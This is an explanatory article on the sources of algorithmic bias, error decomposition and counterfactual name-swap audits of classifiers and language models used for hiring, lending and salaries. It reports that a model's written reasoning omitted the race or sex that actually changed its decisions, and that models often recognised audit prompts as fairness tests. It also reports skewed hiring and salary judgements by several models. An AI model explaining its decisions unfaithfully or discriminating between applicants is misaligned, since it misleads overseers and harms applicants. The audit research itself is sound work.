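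The reminder made the software more accurate, mainly by making its predictions less erratic rather than by reducing statistical bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce the bias, even though their data were still skewed. But most engineers who received the paper didn't follow its advice, and on average those given the paper did worse than those given only the reminder.

This experiment is good evidence that data can matter more than who writes the code. It is much weaker evidence about design in general, because it compared engineers, not architectures or target variables. Every engineer predicted the same target, a test score that the researchers could measure directly. If an equally careful experiment gave every engineer the same hospital records but told half to predict cost and half to predict illness, the results might well show that bias comes mainly from design.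 Cowgill and colleagues also chose how skewed to make the sample, and a milder skew would have reduced the effect of the data. They acknowledge that many of their results may be specific to this setting.

### Splitting a gap into three parts

An engineer with a particular model needs to know why it makes more errors for one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, show how to divide a group's error rate into three parts:

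- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes because of something that nobody measured.
- Statistical bias is the extra error that comes from a model's typical prediction being wrong, for example because it fits a straight line to a curved relationship.
- Variance is the error that arises because a different sample of training examples would have produced a different model.

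With $N$, $S$ and $V$ for these parts, the gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is

$$\left|(N_B-N_A)+(S_B-S_A)+(V_B-V_A)\right|$$

For yes-or-no predictions, the calculation has to weight the parts, because an unstable model is sometimes right by chance where its typical prediction is wrong. The weighted parts still add up to the error rate.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% in group A and 20% in group B, a gap of 12 points.

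| Part | Group A | Group B | Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5 | 8 | 3 | Measure something new that helps to predict B's outcomes |
| Statistical bias | 1 | 3 | 2 | Use a model that can fit B's pattern |
| Variance | 2 | 9 | 7 | Collect more examples from B, or use a more stable model |

If variance falls in proportion to the number of examples, using four times as many examples from group B would reduce its variance from 9 points to 2.25 and the total gap between the groups from 12 points to 5.25. Unlimited examples would eliminate B's variance, but its error rate would still be 11%. Without any of these remedies, forcing the model to have equal error rates would probably make it less accurate for group A.

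It is tempting to assign variance to the data, because more examples reduce it. But it also depends on how flexible the model is. For a simple weighted sum with $k$ adjustable weights and $n$ examples, fitted by least squares, the average variance is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the scatter in the outcomes. With 40 weights and 100 examples, the variance is $0.4\sigma^2$. The engineer can halve it by collecting another 100 examples or by removing 20 weights. Large neural networks don't follow such a simple formula, but for them too variance comes from the combination of a sample and a model. Removing weights may also increase statistical bias, so more examples are usually the safer remedy if the engineer can get them.

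Noise is also hard to attribute to the data or the design alone. The missing measurement is a gap in the data, but somebody chose which measurements to collect. In the earlier example of two groups that became ill at different test scores, the errors disappeared only when the model was given information that distinguished the groups.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on American census records, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced this gap in false negative rates by 40%. But the researchers estimated that even unlimited examples would leave gaps of about four percentage points in false negative rates and about eight in false positive rates.

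Chen and colleagues then looked for where the gap between women and men was widest. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the rates were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that dividing managerial jobs more finely might help, because "manager" may predict a man's salary better than a woman's.

A second test weakens the common assumption that a model always works worst for the smallest groups. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the total, and not for White patients, who made up 70.8%. It was highest for patients in the "other" ethnicity category, who made up 14.8%. Collecting more records from every small group would therefore have put some of the effort into the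 group that the model already served best.

In a third test, on book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for books by women than for books by men. The estimates suggested that more reviews of women's books could remove the whole gap.

The method is seriously limited because it treats the labels as correct. Chen and colleagues leave prejudice in the labels out of their analysis. An engineer could reduce all three parts to zero for the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, and still not notice the bias.

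### Balanced collections of faces

Researchers can test LeCun's remedy directly in face recognition by training a network on equal numbers of men and women. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) states the obvious prediction that more pictures of women should improve accuracy for women, and that balanced data should give similar accuracy for both sexes.

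*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes one such experiment by Albiero and others. They trained two networks from scratch on parts of two large face collections, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of photographs of each. Starting from scratch matters because a network already trained on skewed data may keep some of what it learned.

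*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) compares a network trained on balanced data with a standard one trained on an unbalanced collection. It measures how far apart the men's and women's similarity scores are, using a statistic called d-prime:

$$d'=\frac{|\text{men's average}-\text{women's average}|}{\sqrt{(\text{men's variance}+\text{women's variance})/2}}$$

A d-prime of zero means that the averages for men and women are the same. If the averages differ by 0.05 and both sexes have a standard deviation of 0.10, d-prime is 0.5. The ideal network would have a low d-prime both for pairs of photographs of the same person and for pairs of different people, because one threshold would then treat men and women alike.

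On the original test photographs, the balanced network had a smaller difference only for pairs of photographs showing two different African Americans. When the researchers chose test photographs in which men and women had similar hairstyles, the balanced network had smaller differences for pairs showing different people but larger ones for pairs showing the same person. Balancing the training data therefore did not consistently reduce the differences.

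The hairstyle study attributes the gap largely to the test photographs, in which men's and women's hair differs. This may also explain the gaps in untrained networks, which can't come from skewed training data. Researchers could check by testing many untrained architectures on photographs matched for hair, pose and lighting. If a gap disappeared, it would have come from the photographs rather than the architecture.

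Real women have different hairstyles, so a gap that comes from hair still affects them. A developer could add training pictures of the same women with different hairstyles or make the network ignore hair, but having equal numbers of men and women in the training data does neither.

These experiments concern sex, so they don't show that balanced data is useless for other groups. NIST's results for algorithms from China suggest that training data matter for differences by region. But counting people is a crude way to judge whether a dataset has enough variety. The Verge adds that even a perfectly representative dataset can be a poor choice, since one that matched the British population would be mostly white.

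### Chance differences between models

Much of the evidence on whether bias comes from data or design is based on comparing a few trained models, which may differ by chance. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 simple models on different random samples of the COMPAS records. For one defendant, all 100 predicted rearrest. For another, they split evenly, so the prediction would depend on which model a court used.

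Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If $B_0$ of the $B$ models say no and $B_1$ say yes, it is

$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

A defendant's score is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, make the same prediction. With 101 models, a split of 90 to 11 gives 0.80, and a split of 51 to 50 gives just under 0.50. When the researchers used a more flexible kind of model on the same records, about half of the defendants scored below 0.70 and nearly a quarter scored about 0.50. The predictions were about equally arbitrary for the racial groups they compared.

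Individual models had very different error rates for different groups, but the differences largely cancelled out when averaged over many models. In one set of experiments with COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 2.1 points. Average error rates were also close to equal across groups on most of the other standard datasets, before the researchers applied any method for improving fairness. The pattern held for mortgage records with more than 240,000 examples, so it isn't limited to small datasets.

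Cooper and colleagues also combined the models into a system that makes no prediction when too few of them agree. In an older set of census records, one of the exceptions with a clear gap, this reduced the difference in false negative rates between men and women from 6.3 percentage points to 4.1. Somebody still has to decide the cases left without a prediction, and in that dataset the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of them.

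The people affected still have reason to worry. A court or bank normally uses one model, and its errors harm the people it misjudges, regardless of how 100 other models would have done on average. The experiments also compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can't detect a bias in who gets arrested. They tested new models trained on the COMPAS records, not the commercial score that ProPublica examined.

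If a researcher trains one model on balanced data and another on unbalanced data, a four-point difference in the gap between groups may not be due to the data, because two runs on the same data can differ by as much.

### Pretraining and later training

Data and design are even harder to separate in language models, because developers train them in stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, and fine-tuning and human feedback then change how it answers. If the finished model gives stereotyped answers, either stage could be responsible, or the later stage might have failed to remove a bias that the earlier one introduced.

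To separate the effects of the base model from those of fine-tuning, researchers can take two base models, X and Y, and two sets of fine-tuning examples, 1 and 2, and train each of the four combinations several times. If X1 and X2 give similar answers about different groups, and Y1 and Y2 also resemble each other but differ from the X models, the base models account for most of the difference. If X1 instead resembles Y1, and X2 resembles Y2, but the two pairs differ, fine-tuning accounts for most of it. The two base models should be trained on different text, because a stereotype that both have learned would not show up as a difference between them.

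A developer could learn from such an experiment which stage to work on, but not whether the data or the design is responsible, because each stage has its own examples, filters and loss function. If the stereotyped answers came from pretraining, the developer would still have to change the text and the training method separately to find out which caused them. That is expensive for a large model, so developers often try to correct the problem in later training even when they suspect it began earlier.

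## How does a counterfactual input test work, and what has it found?

Developers who can't tell which stage of training produced a bias can still check whether the finished system has one. In a counterfactual input test, they run the system on pairs of inputs that differ only in a group attribute, or in a sign of it such as a name, and compare the outputs. Social scientists used much the same method to test human employers long before anyone applied it to software.

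### From employers to software

In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers made-up job applications and vary a detail that suggests which group the applicant belongs to. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. The gap was about the same across occupations, industries and employer sizes. Better résumés also increased callbacks more for white-sounding names than for African American-sounding ones.

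*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap persisted in a later American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, where distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so these researchers had to compare averages over many different résumés. Software that keeps no memory of earlier requests can judge the same application under both names, which makes the comparison much more precise.

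### The procedure

A test of a model has six steps:

1. The tester chooses an attribute and a signal for it. In a table, this can be a field such as "sex". In text, it can be an explicit description, a name, a pronoun, a dialect or membership of a club.
2. The tester copies each input and changes only the signal. Using many names for each group keeps one unusual name from deciding the result.
3. The system processes both versions in separate requests with the same settings. Some models answer identical requests differently, so the tester should also run some unchanged copies twice to see how often the output changes by chance.
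4. The tester compares the outputs, by counting changed decisions or by averaging the differences in score.
5. A statistical test shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.
6. The tester repeats all of this with other wordings and formats, because a result may hold for only one way of asking.

Suppose a lender's software judges 1,000 applications twice, once under name A and once under name B.

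| | Accepted under name B | Rejected under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted under name A | 600 | 45 |
| Rejected under name A | 15 | 340 |

The decision changes for 45 + 15 = 60 applications, so the flip rate is 6%. The software accepts 645 applications under name A and 615 under name B, a net gap of 3 percentage points.

The flip rate and the net gap measure different things. If 30 applications had succeeded only under name A and 30 only under name B, the flip rate would still be 6% but the net gap would be zero. Neither group would be worse off overall, but a tester who reported only the net gap would miss that the name had decided the outcome for 60 people.

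McNemar's test shows whether the gap could be due to chance. It uses only the 60 applications with changed decisions, since the other 940 say nothing about which name does better. If neither name had an advantage, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and one would expect about 30 of each. With $b$ and $c$ for the numbers of changes in the two directions, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(45-15)^2}{60}=\frac{900}{60}=15$$

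Chance alone would produce a value of 15 or more only about once in 10,000 tests.

Suppose the tester had instead used two separate samples of 1,000 applicants, with the same acceptance rates of 64.5% and 61.5%. The usual test for comparing two proportions would give a $z$ of about 1.4, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The applicants in the two samples would differ in income, savings and much else, which would obscure the effect of the name. The tester would need about 7,800 applicants in each sample to get evidence as strong as the paired test gives with 1,000.

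The method has other practical advantages. Testers don't need to know the right decision for each applicant, so biased labels such as arrest records can't distort the result. They don't need data on real people's race or sex. They need only the system's outputs, so outsiders can test a commercial product without seeing its code or training data. Above all, unlike a difference between group averages, the test gives direct evidence of whether the signal changes the decision.

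Cowgill and colleagues included such a test in their experiment with 400 engineers, whose programs also evaluated candidates identical except for sex. One weakness of the test is that a name can suggest income as well as race.

### Automatic tests for tables of data

A loan program with 20 input fields has too many possible applicants for anyone to write every test pair by hand. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes Themis, a tool that generates test pairs. The user supplies the input fields and their possible values. Themis makes up a random applicant, runs the program, then reruns it with every other value of the chosen field, such as race. It counts the applicant if any of these changes alters the decision.

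The share of applicants it counts is the causal discrimination score, a flip rate for random inputs. Themis stops when its estimate is precise enough. With $p$ for the current estimate, $r$ for the number of applicants tried so far and $z^*$ for a constant that depends on the desired confidence, the margin of error is

$$z^*\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}$$

For 99% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, about 660 random applicants are enough even in the worst case.

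Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs that predicted income or credit risk, 12 of which used methods designed to prevent discrimination. One of the 12 was a decision tree meant to treat men and women alike. The shares of men and women with a favourable prediction differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing a person's sex altered the prediction in 11.27% of cases. These figures imply that about 5.9% of people did better as one sex and 5.4% as the other, so the effects nearly cancelled out in the overall shares. Changing a person's race could alter the same program's prediction in 38.4% of cases, though its builders had not designed it to ignore race.

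Themis can also search for combinations of fields that affect decisions. If changing race alone alters 30% of decisions, then changing race or age must alter at least 30%, so the tool can skip the larger combination once the smaller one exceeds the user's limit. This cut the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average. In one program, changing race, country of birth or both could alter the prediction for 98.1% of people. Fields with many possible values tend to produce higher percentages because Themis counts a person if any alternative value changes the prediction.

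Later tools search more selectively. *Fairway* (2020) describes Aequitas, which tries random inputs, then slightly changes those that revealed discrimination to find more cases nearby. A method from IBM Research approximates the model's behaviour around one input and uses that to choose the next inputs. These searches give developers more examples to examine, but because the inputs are chosen deliberately, the share that reveal discrimination is not an estimate of the flip rate for ordinary applicants.

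### Swapping words in text

For text, the simplest test replaces one identity word with another. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tested a model that estimates how likely an online comment is to be toxic. It gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" 2%. The likely reason, identified in earlier research, is that "gay" occurs relatively often in training comments labelled as toxic.

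A score contains more information than a yes-or-no decision, so Garg and colleagues measured the average change in score. For a sentence $x$ with $m$ altered versions $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ and a model $f$, the gap is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|f(x)-f(x'_j)\right|$$

The model's scores were 2% with "straight", 4% with "Christian", 28% with "Jewish" and 46% with "Muslim". The score for the sentence about gay people differed from these four by an average of 78 points. For short, harmless comments from a real forum, the average gap was 14 points.

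Garg and colleagues then tried to remove the gap. One method replaced 35 identity words with a single marker, so the model could not tell which group a comment mentioned. This eliminated the gap for those words but only reduced it from 9.1 to 9.0 points for words outside the list. Another method penalized the model during training for scoring paired sentences differently. It reduced the gap to 0.2 points for the listed words and 7.6 for the others. A developer who tests only the listed words will therefore overestimate how well the method worked.

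Some pairs should get different scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrated on comments that people had judged harmless, where such cases are rarer. Other sentences need more than one change. Replacing only "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" leaves the wrong place of worship. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to several identity words in the same text.

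### Generated faces

Changing one attribute of a face while leaving everything else alone is much harder. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. They asked people to rate 5,000 generated faces for skin tone, hair length, age and other features. From the ratings, the researchers worked out which changes to the numbers would darken the skin or lengthen the hair. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so the researchers adjusted the changes to separate hair length from how masculine a face looked.

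They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these pictures too, because the generator did not always produce the intended change. The researchers removed images of children and teenagers, along with unclear or unrealistic images, which left 5,335 faces.

The researchers used the generated faces to test two of their own models, which classified people as male or female. On a copy of the parliamentary portraits from *Gender Shades*, both models made the most errors on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors when the other features were the same. The models made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Age, facial hair and make-up also affected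 the error rate.

Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to hair. Few of the lighter-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so a model that used hair length to guess sex would do worse on the darker-skinned women. If they are right, developers should add pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, instead of only adding pictures of darker-skinned women.

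This explanation is plausible for the two models they tested, but it doesn't show what caused the errors in the products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The image generator also made unintended changes, often adding a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. It tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned man look like a woman, which may have made dark-skinned women easier to classify and so hidden an effect of skin tone. All the researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, whose parent company sold face-analysis software that had done badly in the second *Gender Shades* audit. Whatever the cause, most of the people the software misclassified in the portraits were still darker-skinned women.

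Face recognition is harder to test this way because generated faces don't belong to real people, so there is no record of which images show the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, a 2023 follow-up, used human judgements instead. It tested three public recognition models with 48,000 pairs of generated images and 555,000 judgements, including whether each pair appeared to show the same person.

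### Early audits of language models

Language models suit this kind of test particularly well because a tester can describe almost any decision in words. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no questions where yes was always the better outcome for the person concerned, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. They asked each question about every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts.

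They recorded the probability $p$ that the model would answer yes and converted it to log odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each group's score is the log odds of a yes for that group minus the log odds for a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. Scoring this way detects shifts too small to change a decision.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over white men, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the questions in six other styles. The direction of the bias stayed the same, but emotional language increased it and a formal list of facts reduced it.

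Adding a statement that discrimination was illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographic details, lowered the average score to about 0.15, at which a 50% chance of a yes becomes 54%. Tamkin and colleagues could not establish where the original bias came from. They suggest that the people who rated the model's answers in training may have had unusual preferences, or that training against racism and sexism may have overgeneralized.

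*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found bias in the opposite direction by varying the dialect of a text. The researchers gave 12 models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, texts in African American English and in Standardized American English. In part of the experiment, the two texts had the same meaning, as with "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers asked the models what the writer was like, or what job the writer might have.

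The models linked African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Some of the older models' strongest associations were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among white Americans' most common stereotypes of Black people in the 1930s. In a hypothetical murder case, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

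When Hofmann and colleagues asked the same models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback, all the strongest associations with the words "African American" were positive, while all the strongest associations with the dialect were negative. A test that states a person's race may therefore miss a bias that dialect triggers. These models are now old, so the result needs repeating on current ones.

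### More realistic hiring prompts

Bias can also appear when a test prompt becomes more like a real one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used short hiring prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no racial or gender bias. Bias appeared when they added details that a recruiter might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its website.

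The same instructions against discrimination no longer worked. The gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants rose from 2% to 11% for the openly available model Mistral Small 24B. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6% and 9% when the prompt included material about Meta. Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's website caused the gap, but it was about as large without them.

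Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's race or sex, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either. Rerunning the résumés with different names revealed the bias, but an employer who read only the explanations would have missed it.

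Removing names does not necessarily remove the bias either. Models also favoured applicants who listed an affiliation with Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. The colleges could differ in prestige as well as race, so the researchers tested whether race explained the preference by changing the models' internal calculations. They found the direction in which the internal numbers for Black and white applicants differed on average, and moved every applicant's numbers to the midpoint along it. This greatly reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges, even though they had found the direction using other examples. The models had therefore probably inferred race from the college.

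The same change reduced the gaps in the other tests to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The change requires access to a model's internal calculations, so an employer who rents a commercial model cannot apply it. These experiments used only résumés from information technology and mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so the gaps may differ in an actual hiring system.

### Audits from 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one of the largest audits so far. They took 6,006 real job postings and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each of 14 models judged all 24,024 pairs and decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. The table shows the gap between Black and white names for some of the models.

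| Model | Gap in callback rate (percentage points) | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | White |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | Black |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 | Black |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.16 | No clear difference |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 | Black |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 | Black |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04 | Black |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 | Black |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 | No clear difference |

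GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a flip rate of 5.8%. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Llama-3.1-8B changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, a flip rate of 15%, but its net gap was a fifth of that because changes in one direction offset most of those in the other.

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with complete results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

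Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in the training after pretraining. But they tested only one model from 2023. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, released the same year, favoured Black people and women, so differences between developers may matter as much as when a model was released.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five newer models. Three were commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two were openly available (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people at a time. The applications differed only in the applicant's name, and each name suggested one of four racial groups and one of two sexes.

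The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance. They would expect about two to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a stricter standard, and none met it. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white ones, with a plausible range from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, which is too little to matter for most purposes.

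A finding of no bias is informative only if the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added artificial gaps of known size to some of the rankings and checked whether their analysis detected them. It estimated a gap of 0.5 positions as 0.48 and a gap of 0.1 as 0.08, but it could not distinguish the smaller gap from zero. The study is good evidence against large biases in these settings, but it could have missed small ones, especially in the rankings for lending and medical care.

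The researchers also found that the models could often identify the request as a test. When four applications were identical except for race, the models always ranked them equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference.

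To avoid this problem, the researchers compared applicants of different quality and included each racial group equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. The applicant listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions, at least as much as any racial group gained or lost. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically could introduce a bias of that size without using a biased model.

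### Salaries and summaries

A model that treats groups alike when choosing whom to interview may still treat them differently at another stage. Keita and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o-mini and older or openly available models, 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Male versions received higher average estimates than female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

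The male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in those terms. Keita and colleagues separated the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronoun in a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the salary estimate in three models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. The male-sounding descriptions raised it in every case. Where the name, title and pronoun had a clear effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The full gap is therefore a poor measure of how much a model would change its estimate if only the applicant's sex changed.

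Employers also use models to summarise résumés for a human recruiter or another model. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 artificial résumés for 232 job titles, with the applicants' names varied. Changing the name affected how the summaries praised or judged the applicant more than which facts they included. These differences made later hiring decisions less stable. A test that gives the model the full résumé and asks only for a final decision would miss this effect.

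### Why studies disagree about the direction

The studies disagree partly because they tested different decisions. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews, whereas all five models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for men. These findings are compatible, because an employer could invite more women to interview and still offer them less money. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and others in which models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but assigned them lower salaries.

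The result may also depend on whether a model judges applicants separately or together. In Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked several requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical care and found none. When they reran Lukk's materials on their five models, the results pointed in the same directions as Lukk's but were too uncertain to confirm either effect.

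Even tests of the same model can produce conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two studies that asked one version of ChatGPT 3.5 to screen résumés. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation. The studies used different résumés and prompts, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

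The size of a study also affects how small a difference it can detect. Qwen3.5-397B appears in both of the large 2026 hiring audits. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black applicants by about one percentage point, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear racial difference across their five models. These results are compatible, because Vohra and Ravikiran had 120 hiring applications for each racial group, so a one-point gap in a single model's decisions would amount to about one application.

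Results can also differ because some studies test race and sex together and others test them separately. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. A test that compared applicants only by race would have mixed the two effects.

Most of these audits vary race and sex, but other attributes may matter more. Keita and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed awards related to disability. Age has received little attention since Tamkin and colleagues found a disadvantage for people over 60. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in each pair the same age, and neither Keita and colleagues nor Vohra and Ravikiran varied it. Yet Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must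 face claims that its screening tools discriminated against older workers, as well as against women and Black applicants.

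## When does a counterfactual input test mislead?

A counterfactual input test changes one sign of a person's group and keeps the rest of the input the same, but the rest often depends on the person's group too.

### Proxies

Suppose a lender's software never receives an applicant's sex, but rejects everyone who has taken a career break of more than a year and approves everyone else. If 10% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have taken such a break, the software approves 90% of the men and 60% of the women. If a tester adds a field for sex, or changes "Mr" to "Ms" on the form, no decision changes. The flip rate is therefore zero, even though the software rejects women four times as often as men.

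The test misses the gap between men and women because it changes each applicant's title (Mr or Ms) but not their work history. That history still includes the career break, which is a proxy for sex.

*Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a similar case in its chapter *A broader view of discrimination*. A study whose researchers included current and former Uber employees found that women who drove for the company earned 7% less per active hour than men, although the algorithm that assigned trips ignored gender. The gap came from where people drove, how much experience they had and how fast they drove. A tester who varied the driver's name might find that riders cancelled more often on women, but would not discover any of these three causes. The researchers did not consider any of them to be discrimination, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think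 all three could be, partly because women tended to live and drive in safer areas, where they earned less.

The simplest remedy is to compare approval rates between groups as well as running the swaps. This would reveal the lender's gap, but not how much of it comes from differences that sex causes. Estimating that share requires a theory of cause and effect.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a stricter requirement. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, and had everything that group membership causes changed as well. To check this, a tester needs a causal model, a set of equations stating which facts about a person affect which others. The calculation has three steps:

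1. Use what is known about the person to estimate their background factors, the things about them that nothing else in the model causes.
2. Change the group attribute.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the attribute, keep the background factors the same, and run the system again.

With $A$ for the attribute, $X$ for the other known facts, $U$ for the background factors and $\hat Y$ for the prediction, the requirement is

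$$P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)=P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute. The left side is the probability of a prediction for the person as they are, and the right side is its probability had their attribute been $a'$.

Kusner and colleagues give car insurance as an example. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. People of one race like red cars more than others do, but they drive no more aggressively. Suppose a driver's liking for red is $X=U+A$, where $U$ is aggression and $A$ is 1 for people of that race and 0 for everyone else. A driver of that race with an aggression of 3 has an $X$ of 4. The table shows what happens to her risk score, calculated in two ways, when a tester changes her race.

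| Risk score | Only the race field changes | Her liking for red changes too |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | Stays at 4 | Falls from 4 to 3 |
| $X-A$ | Rises from 3 to 4 | Stays at 3 |

The ordinary input test passes a score of $X$, which overcharges her because of her race, and fails a score of $X-A$, which measures her aggression correctly. In this example, the insurer has to use race in the calculation to avoid penalising people for it.

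The main difficulty with this approach is that it needs a causal model, which data alone can rarely determine. In the lending example, someone would have to decide which women would have taken a career break had they been men. If everyone who would take a break as a man would also take one as a woman, 30 of every 100 women would go from rejection to approval, and none would go the other way. If taking a break as a man is unrelated to taking one as a woman, 36 of the 40 women with breaks would have been approved as men, but 6 of the 60 without breaks would have been rejected. The decision would then change for 42% of women rather than 30%, yet both assumptions fit the lender's records perfectly. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even data from experiments.

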